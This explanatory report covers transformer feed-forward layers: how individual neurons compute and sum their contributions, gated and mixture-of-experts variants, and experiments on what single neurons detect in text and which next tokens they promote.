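# Feed-forward layers in transformers and what their individual neurons encode

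## What is a feed-forward layer, and what is a neuron in it?

A feed-forward layer is one of the two main kinds of layer in a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. It transforms the vector for each piece of text without using the vectors of the surrounding text. Researchers also call it the MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron. Its hidden units are called neurons. In most transformers, these layers hold more than half of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

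### From text to a next-token prediction

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Common strings of characters are single tokens, and rarer ones are split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, as Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Vocabularies have grown since then, and the one described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has 262,000 tokens.

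The model looks each token up in a table and replaces it with a vector, an ordered list of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original table entry plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. One layer's output reaches another only through this stream.

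Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's residual stream.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

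### The layer as a sum over neurons

Let $x$ be the vector for one token as it enters the feed-forward layer. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, with the bias terms put back in, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top + b)\,V + c.$$

$K$ and $V$ are matrices with one row of $d$ numbers per neuron, and $b$ and $c$ are vectors of learned constants. Many recent models leave the constants out. The activation function $f$ acts on each number separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

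Matrix notation hides how simple this is. Write $k_i$ for the $i$-th row of $K$ and $v_i$ for the $i$-th row of $V$. Without biases the same equation becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each term of the sum belongs to one neuron. The vector $k_i$ holds the neuron's input weights, and the dot product $x \cdot k_i$ measures how far $x$ points in their direction. The activation function turns this product into the neuron's activation, $a_i$. The vector $v_i$ holds the neuron's output weights, and the layer adds $a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues call the input weights keys and the output weights values, by analogy with memory lookup. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation there is large.

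Some writers use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network. This report follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), which uses the word only for the values that come after the activation function.

This example uses a layer small enough to compute by hand, with $d = 2$, three neurons, ReLU and no biases. The incoming vector is $x = (2, 1)$.

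| Neuron | Input weights | Dot product with $x$ | Activation | Output weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The contributions sum to $(1, 2)$, which is the layer's output. Adding it to the incoming vector gives the new residual vector, $(2,1) + (1,2) = (3,3)$.

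Neuron 2 has the largest output weights of the three and adds nothing, because its activation is zero. Its turn comes with other inputs. For $x = (0, -1)$ the activations are 0, 1 and 1, and the layer outputs $(4, 3)$, most of it from neuron 2. So a neuron's output weights fix what it can add, and the token at hand decides whether and how strongly it does so. (Real models also rescale $x$ to a standard size before the layer reads it, a step this example skips.)

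In a trained model, many neurons are inactive on any given input. Geva and colleagues ran 4,000 random stretches of text through a 16-layer ReLU model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had a positive activation on a typical example. Later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions such as GELU and Swish, which can output small negative numbers, so an inactive neuron in these models is one whose activation is close to zero.

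### How many parameters, how many neurons

In the classic design, the residual stream has $d$ dimensions and each feed-forward layer has $4d$ neurons, so $K$ and $V$ hold $4d^2$ parameters each, or $8d^2$ together. An attention layer has four $d \times d$ matrices, or $4d^2$ parameters. This is why feed-forward layers are often said to make up two thirds of a transformer's parameters. That fraction excludes the embedding and unembedding matrices and assumes $4d$ neurons per layer.

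The largest GPT-2 has 48 blocks and $d = 1{,}600$, so each feed-forward layer has 6,400 neurons and about 20.5 million parameters, compared with 10.2 million in the attention layer of the same block. The whole model has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* published machine-written explanations for all of them. These neurons all read from and write to the same 1,600-dimensional residual stream, so there are 192 neurons per dimension.

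Two design changes complicate the count for a recent model. One affects how a neuron computes its activation, and the other affects which neurons the model computes.

### Gated neurons

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried feed-forward layers in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Call them the gate weights $g_i$ and the linear weights $u_i$. In the version that caught on, SwiGLU, the activation is

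$$a_i = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The rest of the layer is unchanged, so each neuron's activation still multiplies its output weights and the layer sums the results. Because the layer now has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in a model with $d = 768$, to keep the parameter count the same. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model had a prediction error (log-perplexity) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the reasons for the advantage as poorly understood.

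Gated layers have largely replaced the plain kind, according to *Prox* (2026). SwiGLU is the most widely used variety, found in Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. Google's Gemma 2 models use a similar variety with GELU in place of Swish.

The sign of an activation now matters to anyone studying neurons. Suppose the gate reading $x \cdot g_i$ is 2, which Swish turns into about 1.76. If the linear reading $x \cdot u_i$ is 3, the activation is 5.3, and the layer adds 5.3 times the neuron's output weights. If the linear reading is −3, the activation is −5.3, and the layer subtracts the same amount. With a gate reading of −10, Swish returns almost exactly zero, so the activation is close to zero whether the linear reading is 3 or −3. A slightly negative gate reading reverses the sign of the linear reading. For example, Swish turns a gate reading of −1 into −0.27, so a linear reading of −3 gives an activation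 of 0.8.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that one gated neuron can push the residual stream in a certain direction in one context and in the opposite direction in another. They also warn against treating Swish as a smooth ReLU, because they found neurons for which the weakly negative region clearly matters. The sign of a neuron's activation is also a convention, since reversing the signs of both the linear weights and the output weights flips the activation's sign but leaves its effect on the stream unchanged. An activation of −5 therefore means little unless one also looks at the output weights.

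A practical way to deal with this is to count each gated neuron twice. When the gate reading $x \cdot g_i$ is large and positive, Swish hardly changes it, so the activation is close to the product $(x \cdot g_i)(x \cdot u_i)$. That product is large and positive when $x$ points along $g_i + u_i$, and large and negative when $x$ points along $g_i - u_i$. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) splits every neuron by the sign of its activation and treats the halves as separate units, each with one input direction and one output direction. The two input directions are roughly at right angles, so there is no reason to expect the two halves to respond to related things.

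### Mixtures of experts

The second change is the mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces one large feed-forward layer with many small ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The model computes only the selected experts and adds up their outputs, each scaled by a weight from the router. Each expert has neurons like those described above. The name "expert" is misleading, because the design doesn't assign experts to subjects.

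Developers use mixtures of experts because they make a model larger while keeping the computation per token nearly the same. Li and Rothermel (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, call the design standard in large language models. Across more than 2,000 training runs, they found that quality kept rising with the total number of expert parameters at every level of active parameters they tried. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists thirteen open-weight models from a public leaderboard in June 2026, of which eleven are mixtures of experts and the other two are Gemma models.

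DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is an example of how this affects the neuron count. It has 61 blocks and $d = 7{,}168$. Every block has a mixture-of-experts layer with 385 experts of 3,072 neurons each. One shared expert processes every token, and the router sends each token to 6 of the other 384. In the first three blocks, a fixed formula picks those 6 based only on which token it is. Later blocks pick them using a learned score computed from the token's vector. The totals in the table follow from these dimensions.

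| | GPT-2 (largest) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 48 | 61 |
| Residual stream dimensions ($d$) | 1,600 | 7,168 |
| Neurons per feed-forward layer | 6,400 | 1,182,720 |
| Neurons in the model | 307,200 | about 72 million |
| Neurons computed per token, per layer | 6,400 | 21,504 |
| Neurons computed per token, whole model | 307,200 | about 1.3 million |
| Feed-forward parameters | about 0.98 billion of 1.5 billion | about 1.55 trillion of 1.6 trillion |

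DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 235 times as many neurons as GPT-2, but it computes only about four times as many for any one token. In each layer, that is three neurons per dimension of the stream, close to the old factor of four. The two-thirds rule no longer holds, since feed-forward layers contain about 97% of the model's parameters and roughly 58% of the 49 billion used to process a single token.

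A silent neuron differs from a neuron in an expert that the router did not select. The model computes the silent neuron's activation and gets a value near zero, but it computes no activation for the neuron in the unselected expert. That neuron adds nothing, even if its input weights match the token's vector very well, so any account of when it fires has to cover the router as well as its own weights.

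During DeepSeek-V4's training, its developers limited the linear reading to between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10 to suppress extreme values that had destabilized training. As a result, no activation could go much beyond 100 in either direction. The developers also widened the residual stream to four parallel vectors per token. Each layer still receives a single vector of 7,168 numbers, which is a weighted mixture of the four, so the inside of the feed-forward layer is unchanged.

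### Why neurons are natural units to look at

A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described in any coordinate system. The individual neurons are the coordinates the architecture happens to use. The usual reason for studying them in particular is that the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately, which distinguishes these coordinates from the alternatives.

Without an activation function, a feed-forward layer would compute $xW_1W_2$. Rotating the hidden values by a matrix $R$ and undoing the rotation before $W_2$ gives $xW_1RR^{-1}W_2$, which is the same function, so the original hidden coordinates would be no more special than the rotated ones. With ReLU, the choice of coordinates matters because ReLU acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns the hidden values $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate them by 90 degrees to $(1, 1)$, ReLU leaves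 them unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead. A set of coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way is called a privileged basis. Ferrando and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that single neurons are more likely than arbitrary directions to mean something by themselves.

The residual stream has no such basis by design, because layers only read it through matrices and add to it. For example, if we rotate everything that touches the stream in the small layer from earlier by 90 degrees, the incoming vector $(2, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 2)$, and the input weights become $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The dot products are still 2, −1 and 1, so the activations are still 2, 0 and 1. With rotated output weights, the new residual vector is $(-3, 3)$, which is the old answer $(3, 3)$ rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation changes what each coordinate of the stream means without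 changing any neuron's activation. If the rest of the model is rotated the same way, its predictions don't change either.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied a random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream of a 200-million-parameter model, after simplifying the model's rescaling step so that it treated all directions alike. The loss changed by less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. But in each layer, typically 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinate system is truly arbitrary. They tentatively attributed these outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate of the weights. The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*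 supports this explanation, finding that models trained with plain gradient descent, which lacks that scaling, did not have the special coordinates. The post replicated the outliers in a model of only 12 million parameters, so the evidence at large scale is weaker.

The stream's coordinates are thus somewhat special in practice. This is a side effect of training, and the model does not need it to work. Consistent with this, McCann (2026) found in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained small transformers compute the same function in stream coordinates that differ by essentially a random rotation, and that one matrix multiplication per pair of models aligns them.

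### Features, and neurons with one meaning or several

A neuron might stand for a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents. A feature could be "this text is in French" or "the last word was a surname". Under this definition, a feature may be the activation of one neuron or a pattern spread over many.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron that fired only on LaTeX commands would be monosemantic, but it would be polysemantic if it also fired on the names of rivers. A privileged basis makes monosemantic neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and many neurons in real models are polysemantic. One possible explanation, known as superposition, is that a layer has more features to represent than it has neurons.

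How interpretable a neuron seems can depend on how much of its activation range one looks at. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a reader could tell one neuron's examples from another's in Gemma 3 4B. They compared the neurons with the units of a separate network trained to imitate the layer with few active units. The neurons did about as well as those units when the examples were only the texts with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range.

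## What does the feed-forward layer add that attention does not?

The usual account is that attention moves information between positions and the feed-forward layer applies a non-linear function at each position. This is fairly accurate, but experiments that remove feed-forward layers show that attention can compensate for their loss more than their share of the parameters would suggest.

### Averages and thresholds

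An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every vector by a fixed matrix, then averages the results using positive weights that sum to one. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the attention weights stay fixed, the layer's output is a linear function of the vectors it averages. If the text has only one token, the single weight has to be 1, so a whole stack of attention layers reduces to one matrix multiplication, apart from rescaling.

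A ReLU neuron can respond only when two conditions both hold, which a linear function can't do. Suppose one coordinate of a token's vector, $a$, is 1 if the text is British and 0 otherwise, and another, $b$, is 1 if the current word is "the" and 0 otherwise. When both are 1, the linear function $w_a a + w_b b$ gives the sum of its values for each alone, so if those values are zero, the sum is too. A ReLU neuron with input weights $(1, 1)$ and a bias of $-1$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other three cases.

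Attention as a whole is not linear, because the attention weights depend on the vectors. But that non-linearity only affects how much each token contributes to the average. It doesn't give the model a general-purpose function to apply to the result.

### Does attention alone make all tokens alike?

Repeated averaging tends to make things similar, and one well-known theorem says how fast. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks made only of attention layers, with no feed-forward layers and no skip connections, the additions that create the residual stream. Let $r_L$ measure how far the token vectors are from one common vector after $L$ layers. They proved that

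$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = \frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}},$$

where $\beta$ bounds the size of the weights, $H$ is the number of heads and $d_{qk}$ is the dimension of the vectors that the heads compare. With $c = 1$ and a starting distance of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three. This is called rank collapse, since a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one.

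The collapse is so fast because it is self-reinforcing. When the token vectors are similar, every position computes nearly the same attention weights and so receives nearly the same average, which makes the vectors entering the next layer even more similar.

The theorem guarantees collapse only if the weights and the initial distance are small enough, although Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range. Their proof also requires every token to attend to every other, whereas tokens in GPT-style models attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, removed this condition and proved that collapse is exponential in such models too. They also showed that the rescaling step between layers can prevent complete collapse for suitable weights, whereas Dong and colleagues had argued that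 it plays no role.

The evidence suggests that skip connections, rather than feed-forward layers, keep tokens distinct. In the theory of Dong and colleagues, a feed-forward layer only loosens the bound, by an amount that depends on how much it can stretch differences between vectors. A skip connection gives the original vectors a route around the attention layers. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from three trained models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the token vectors collapsed quickly, and the feed-forward layers did not seem to help. They warn that this test puts the feed-forward layers at a disadvantage, because the inputs to those layers were unlike any in training.

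Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, goes further and proves that attention with skip connections, even without a feed-forward layer, increases the rank of almost any input whose rank is not already at its maximum. Exact rank is a weak guarantee, since nearly identical vectors can still have full rank. Models that Ndubuaku and colleagues trained without feed-forward layers, but with skip connections and normalization, provide a more direct check. In a 20-layer model, the effective rank, which discounts directions with very little variation, never fell below 173 out of a possible 512.

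### Removing, sharing and moving the layers

Even if feed-forward layers are not needed to prevent collapse, a model may lose something else without them, and what it loses depends heavily on how the experimenter uses the freed parameters.

In *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need*, Pires, Lopes and colleagues (2023) worked with a 228-million-parameter translation model. Its six-layer encoder reads the English sentence, and its six-layer decoder writes the German one. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

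| Feed-forward layers | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| One in every layer (standard) | 228M | 35.6 |
| None in the decoder | 178M | 35.2 |
| None in the encoder | 178M | 34.7 |
| One shared by all twelve layers | 136M | 34.5 |
| None | 127M | 33.5 |
| One wide layer shared across the encoder, none in the decoder | 228M | 36.5 |

The last model has 49,152 neurons in its single feed-forward layer, twelve times the usual number, and outperforms the standard design. So separate feed-forward layers were largely redundant here, but the total number of neurons still mattered. Sharing attention weights across layers hurt performance much more than sharing feed-forward weights. A decoder-only version, closer to a language model, gave a smaller gain, from 35.8 to 36.1. Translation is also an easy test, because the source sentence supplies most of the content of the output.

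Two language-modelling studies removed every feed-forward layer and trained from scratch, with conflicting results. Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, trained models of up to 726 million parameters, and the table below uses the results on Wikipedia text. Ndubuaku and colleagues trained smaller models for much longer, mostly on a synthetic corpus rich in worked reasoning. Loss is the average prediction error in nats. An increase of 0.47 means that the probability the model gives the correct next token falls, on geometric average, to about 63% of what it was before.

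| Study and what was kept equal | Parameters with | Parameters without | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerber: depth and width | 323M | 121M | 0.445 |
| Gerber: parameters, by widening | 323M | 322M | 0.332 |
| Gerber: parameters, by deepening | 323M | 322M | 0.505 |
| Ndubuaku: depth and width | 87M | 24M | 0.470 |
| Ndubuaku: training compute | 43M | 24M | 0.263 |
| Ndubuaku: parameters, by deepening | 24M | 24M | 0.0055 |
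| Ndubuaku: parameters, on web text | 24M | 24M | 0.040 |

In both experiments, deleting the feed-forward layers hurt performance substantially. Giving the freed parameters to attention recovered little or made performance worse in Gerber's experiment, but closed almost the whole gap in the newer one.

The later result deserves more weight within the range it tested. Gerber trained each model once, on roughly 130 million tokens, with little tuning. Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and trained on up to 105 billion tokens. Their gap at equal parameters shrank from 0.046 after 5 billion tokens to 0.019 after 30 billion, so training length matters a lot. They also normalized the vectors that attention heads compare, and without this step the attention-only model failed to train at the chosen learning rate. A poorly tuned attention-only model therefore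 looks much worse than it has to. But their largest model has 87 million parameters, so the study doesn't show what would happen at 100 billion. At equal parameters, the attention-only model also needs about twice the computation per token.

Neither study suggests that the standard arrangement is best. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) removed feed-forward layers from some blocks and widened them in others, keeping the parameter count fixed, in models of 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Concentrating the layers in the middle 70% of blocks beat the usual even spread on multiple tasks. Concentrating them in only 10% to 30% of blocks generally did worse, with perplexity on Wikipedia text 1.6% to 19% worse than the baseline, probably because the model then has too few non-linear steps in sequence,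 however wide each one is. Width matters less over a modest range. When Gerber halved the number of neurons per dimension and widened the rest of the model to compensate, the loss rose only from 3.001 to 3.013.

### How a neuron can respond to text it never receives

A feed-forward layer processes one token's vector at a time, yet some of its neurons respond to the surrounding text. For example, a neuron might fire on the word "the" in a British newspaper but not in an American one. How can it do this if the layer has no access to the other words?

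Attention runs before the feed-forward layer in each block and adds a summary of the earlier text to the vector for "the". The vector therefore already differs between the two newspapers when it reaches the feed-forward layer.

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, makes this explicit enough to predict which neurons will respond to context. The method covers the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the 12-block version of the model, and needs the model's weights and a single sample text:

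1. Choose heads that average broadly. Six of the twelve heads in the first layer spread their attention over a long stretch of text, with weights that depend only weakly on which words are there.
2. Fix the denominators. To make its weights sum to one, a head divides each token's score by a total over all the tokens so far. For a broad head this total changes little from text to text, so Gibson measures it once, on an ordinary "calibration text", and reuses it.
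3. Compute what each word contributes. With the totals fixed, any word in the vocabulary adds a calculable amount to a given neuron's input. The calculation takes the word's vector through the six heads' matrices and compares the result with the neuron's input weights.
4. Keep the neurons with large contributions. Gibson looks at the word with the 20th-largest contribution, positive or negative, and keeps the neuron if that contribution exceeds a threshold.

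For neuron $j$, the input from the earlier text is then approximately

$$\sum_i p_i \, c_j(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the word at position $i$, $c_j(x_i)$ is its contribution and $p_i$ is a weight that depends on position. To take invented numbers, if four earlier words have equal weights of 1/4 and contribute 6, 6, 0 and −4, the neuron receives 2 from its context. The attention layer delivers only this kind of sum. The neuron's activation function then acts on it, together with whatever the current word contributes.

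Gibson did the calculation for the word "the" in the middle of the model's context window. Gibson set the threshold low enough to keep at least 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, and the paper's abstract gives the number as "hundreds". Most of the neurons kept have a recognizable topic, such as astronomy, election polling, law enforcement or programming. For some, the top contributions are only oddly tokenized fragments.

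Neuron 704 is the main example. Words such as "favour", "programme" and "BBC" raise its input, while "color", "center" and "Texas" lower it. The neuron did not activate on the calibration text, so Gibson could not have found it by looking for activity there. The paper calls it a detector of Commonwealth as opposed to American English. But its word list also includes "Scotland", "NHS" and "MPs", and its automatically generated label in the appendix is "UK Culture and Governance". The weights alone don't show whether the neuron responds more to spelling or to subject, and the two usually occur together in ordinary text.

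To test the approximation, Gibson ran 1,000 web texts through the model and compared the predicted input from the six heads with the real input. The median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95, and the formula left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. It does worse on text with an unusual proportion of common function words, and it consistently underestimates the input to a religion neuron on the Bible. The test measures only the input from six heads, while whether the neuron fires also depends on the other heads and the word itself. The method covers only the first layer, where attention still reads unprocessed word vectors, and it does not carry over easily to models that encode position by rotating the vectors that heads compare.

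### Where the division of labour breaks down

The attention-only models show that attention can take over storing information, although a popular summary assigns storage to feed-forward layers and routing to attention. In ordinary transformers, Ndubuaku and colleagues found that the matrix of the neurons' output weights keeps spreading over more directions for much of training, which they read as the accumulation of content. In models without feed-forward layers, the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream did this instead. Attention also helps recall facts in ordinary models, as discussed in the later section on factual recall.

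Those models lost little, and mostly on tokens with few clues before them, where the prediction has to come from the weights. After 31 billion training tokens, the gap on the opening questions in the synthetic corpus was 0.052 nats per token, about five times the average. The researchers had expected the largest gap on answers to memorization exercises but did not find it there. On a science quiz that supplies a passage with the answer, the attention-only model did better, at 74% against 66%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it did worse, at 11% against 13%. After training on web text, however, it did better on LAMBADA, at 20% against 18%. Whether a task calls for stored knowledge or for information in the prompt therefore depends partly on the model's training data.

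Feed-forward layers also affect how strongly context shows up in a token's vector, according to Kobayashi and colleagues, cited by Ikeda and colleagues. This makes sense because a non-linear function can amplify one part of attention's output and suppress another. Some of attention's work is also dispensable. *ShishuLM* (2025) removed attention from the top layers of language models before training, leaving only feed-forward layers there, and the models performed about as well as full ones of the same size.

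## How does one neuron turn a pattern in the text into a prediction?

A neuron's input weights match some pattern in the text so far, and its output weights raise the logits of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. Geva and colleagues proposed this account in the study that introduced the names "key" and "value". It fits many single neurons, mostly in the upper layers of a model, but it is less useful for predicting what a whole layer will do, because hundreds of neurons fire on the same token.

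The names "key" and "value" come from an earlier design, the key-value memory network. It compares a query vector with every stored key, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. A feed-forward layer does nearly the same thing, but its activations don't have to sum to one, so a better match in one neuron doesn't lower another neuron's activation.

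### Which texts make a neuron fire

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. Then they cut every training sentence into prefixes, so that "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs", and computed each neuron's activation at the end of each prefix.

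For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes that activated it most and looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The student labelled a pattern "shallow" if the prefixes shared wording, such as the same last word, and "semantic" if they shared a topic or meaning.

| Layer | Neuron | Pattern | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 449 | Ends with "substitutes" | shallow |
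| 6 | 2546 | Military text ending with "base" or "bases" | both |
| 10 | 2997 | Something is part of a group | semantic |
| 13 | 2989 | Ends with a time range | semantic |
| 16 | 1935 | TV shows | semantic |

The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

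Neuron 895 in layer 5 is an example of what these labels cover. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with the word "press", which may mean pushing a button, the news media or a wrestling move, so the neuron responds mostly to the word, whatever it means. The student also marked four prefixes as related to news, three of which are among the 21. The last three prefixes fit neither pattern. Two of them end with "switched", but a pattern needs at least three prefixes. Since patterns can overlap as they do here, an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't imply 3.6 unrelated meanings.

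This evidence is limited because only one person labelled each neuron, and 25 prefixes are a tiny part of what a neuron responds to in such a large corpus. The researchers argued that a pattern would be unlikely to appear three times among random sentences, but they did not measure how often students would find such a pattern in random sentences.

In a second test, which did not depend on human judgement, the researchers took the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated each of 100 neurons per layer and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token generally changed the activation more than removing the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers. This fits the students' finding that upper neurons depend less on the exact final word.

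### Which tokens a neuron favours

To read a neuron's output weights, one can treat them as if they were the model's final vector. The unembedding matrix, which turns that vector into logits, has one column $e_w$ for each token $w$, and the logit of $w$ is the dot product of the final vector with $e_w$. Since the final vector is a sum that includes the neuron's contribution $a_i v_i$, the neuron's direct share of that logit is

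$$a_i\,(v_i \cdot e_w),$$

apart from the rescaling that most models apply first. The factor $v_i \cdot e_w$ depends only on the weights. Computing it for every token and sorting the results gives a list of the tokens that the neuron favours, without running the model on any text. The activation $a_i$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative activation turns the list upside down.

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and its output weights give " an" a score of 1.0 and " a" a score of 0.1. The neuron then raises the logit of " an" by 1.8 more than that of " a", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. If " a" was three times as likely as " an" before, " an" is now about twice as likely.

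If the key-value account is right, the top token on a neuron's list should often be the one that follows the texts that activate the neuron. Geva and colleagues took the prefix that activated each neuron most strongly and checked whether the next token in the training text matched the neuron's top token. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, up to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token picked at random from the vocabulary.

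That baseline is very low, since text consists largely of common words and a guess that favoured them would do much better than a uniform one. But the test is also strict, because most patterns allow many continuations and only the one that followed in a single text counts as correct. The researchers also looked at the 100 neurons whose output weights, when turned into probabilities, gave the highest probability to a single token. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token followed at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. The best cases are close to stored phrases. The top token for one neuron in layer 15 is "part", which followed 92% of its strongest prefixes, including one that ended with "owing in large". For a neuron in layer 16, it is "line", as in "ship of the line", which followed 84%.

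This works much better in late layers because early neurons also affect the logits indirectly. An early neuron's contribution stays in the residual stream until the end, so the formula for its direct share of the logits still holds. But every later layer also takes that contribution as input, and the resulting changes in those layers' outputs can easily matter more than the direct share. A neuron in the last block has no later layers to influence, so its direct share is its whole effect.

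Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may also represent information in a different space from the one the unembedding matrix reads. They doubted that feed-forward layers alone could cause this, because a model that only looked up values and added them together would naturally use a single shared space. Attention therefore probably plays a part.

### What happens when hundreds of neurons fire

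In the same model, Geva and colleagues compared the top token of each layer's summed output with the top token of each of its neurons, on 4,000 prefixes the model had not seen in training. In every layer, the summed output's top token matched the top token of none of that layer's neurons for at least 68% of the prefixes.

For example, suppose one neuron adds 3 to the logit of "dog" and 2 to that of "cat", and another adds 3 to "fish" and 2 to "cat". Together they add 4 to "cat" and 3 to each of the others, so the layer raises "cat" the most, even though each neuron alone raises a different token more.

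The exceptions were mostly easy predictions. Where at least one neuron made the same prediction as the layer, the target token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. The researchers suggested that single neurons may "cache" very common patterns, while other predictions need many neurons.

The layer's output is only one of the additions to the residual stream. In the large majority of cases, the stream's top token before a feed-forward layer was also the model's prediction, even though the layer's own top token was usually different. When a layer did change the stream's top token, the new one was rarely the layer's own. More often it was a third token, a compromise between the two. In 100 such cases from the final layer, 66 changes were to a word with a distant meaning, such as from "people" to "same", and 34 were to a related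 word, such as from "gastric" to "stomach".

### Promoting concepts

A neuron's top-ranked token is a narrow summary of the neuron, because the tokens ranked just below it often have something in common with it. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had graduate students look for concepts shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens for each of 160 neurons in the same WikiText model and 120 neurons in the 12-layer GPT-2. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another's consisted of words such as "which", "whose" and "whom".

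This time the researchers included a control, by mixing in random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones.

| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The single-neuron and whole-layer figures exclude "concepts" that were only common function words or punctuation. Students also found patterns in random lists, so part of the score for real neurons comes from the search for patterns itself. But the remaining difference is large, and the concepts were not confined to the upper layers. The output of a whole layer was no more readable than a random vector, which fits the earlier finding that the sum does not resemble its parts.

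The researchers also tested whether neurons mostly raise the right tokens or lower the wrong ones, since their key-value study had suggested that a feed-forward layer might "veto" the top-ranked token in the stream. They examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these neurons added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the strongest of them added 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average was only 0.1, and the token mostly lost its lead because others rose above it.

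The last few layers are an exception, since some neurons there strongly suppress the leading token. Later studies of other models also found more suppression near the end. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron that lowers the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly used as years. They found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens typically appear in later layers than neurons that promote a set.

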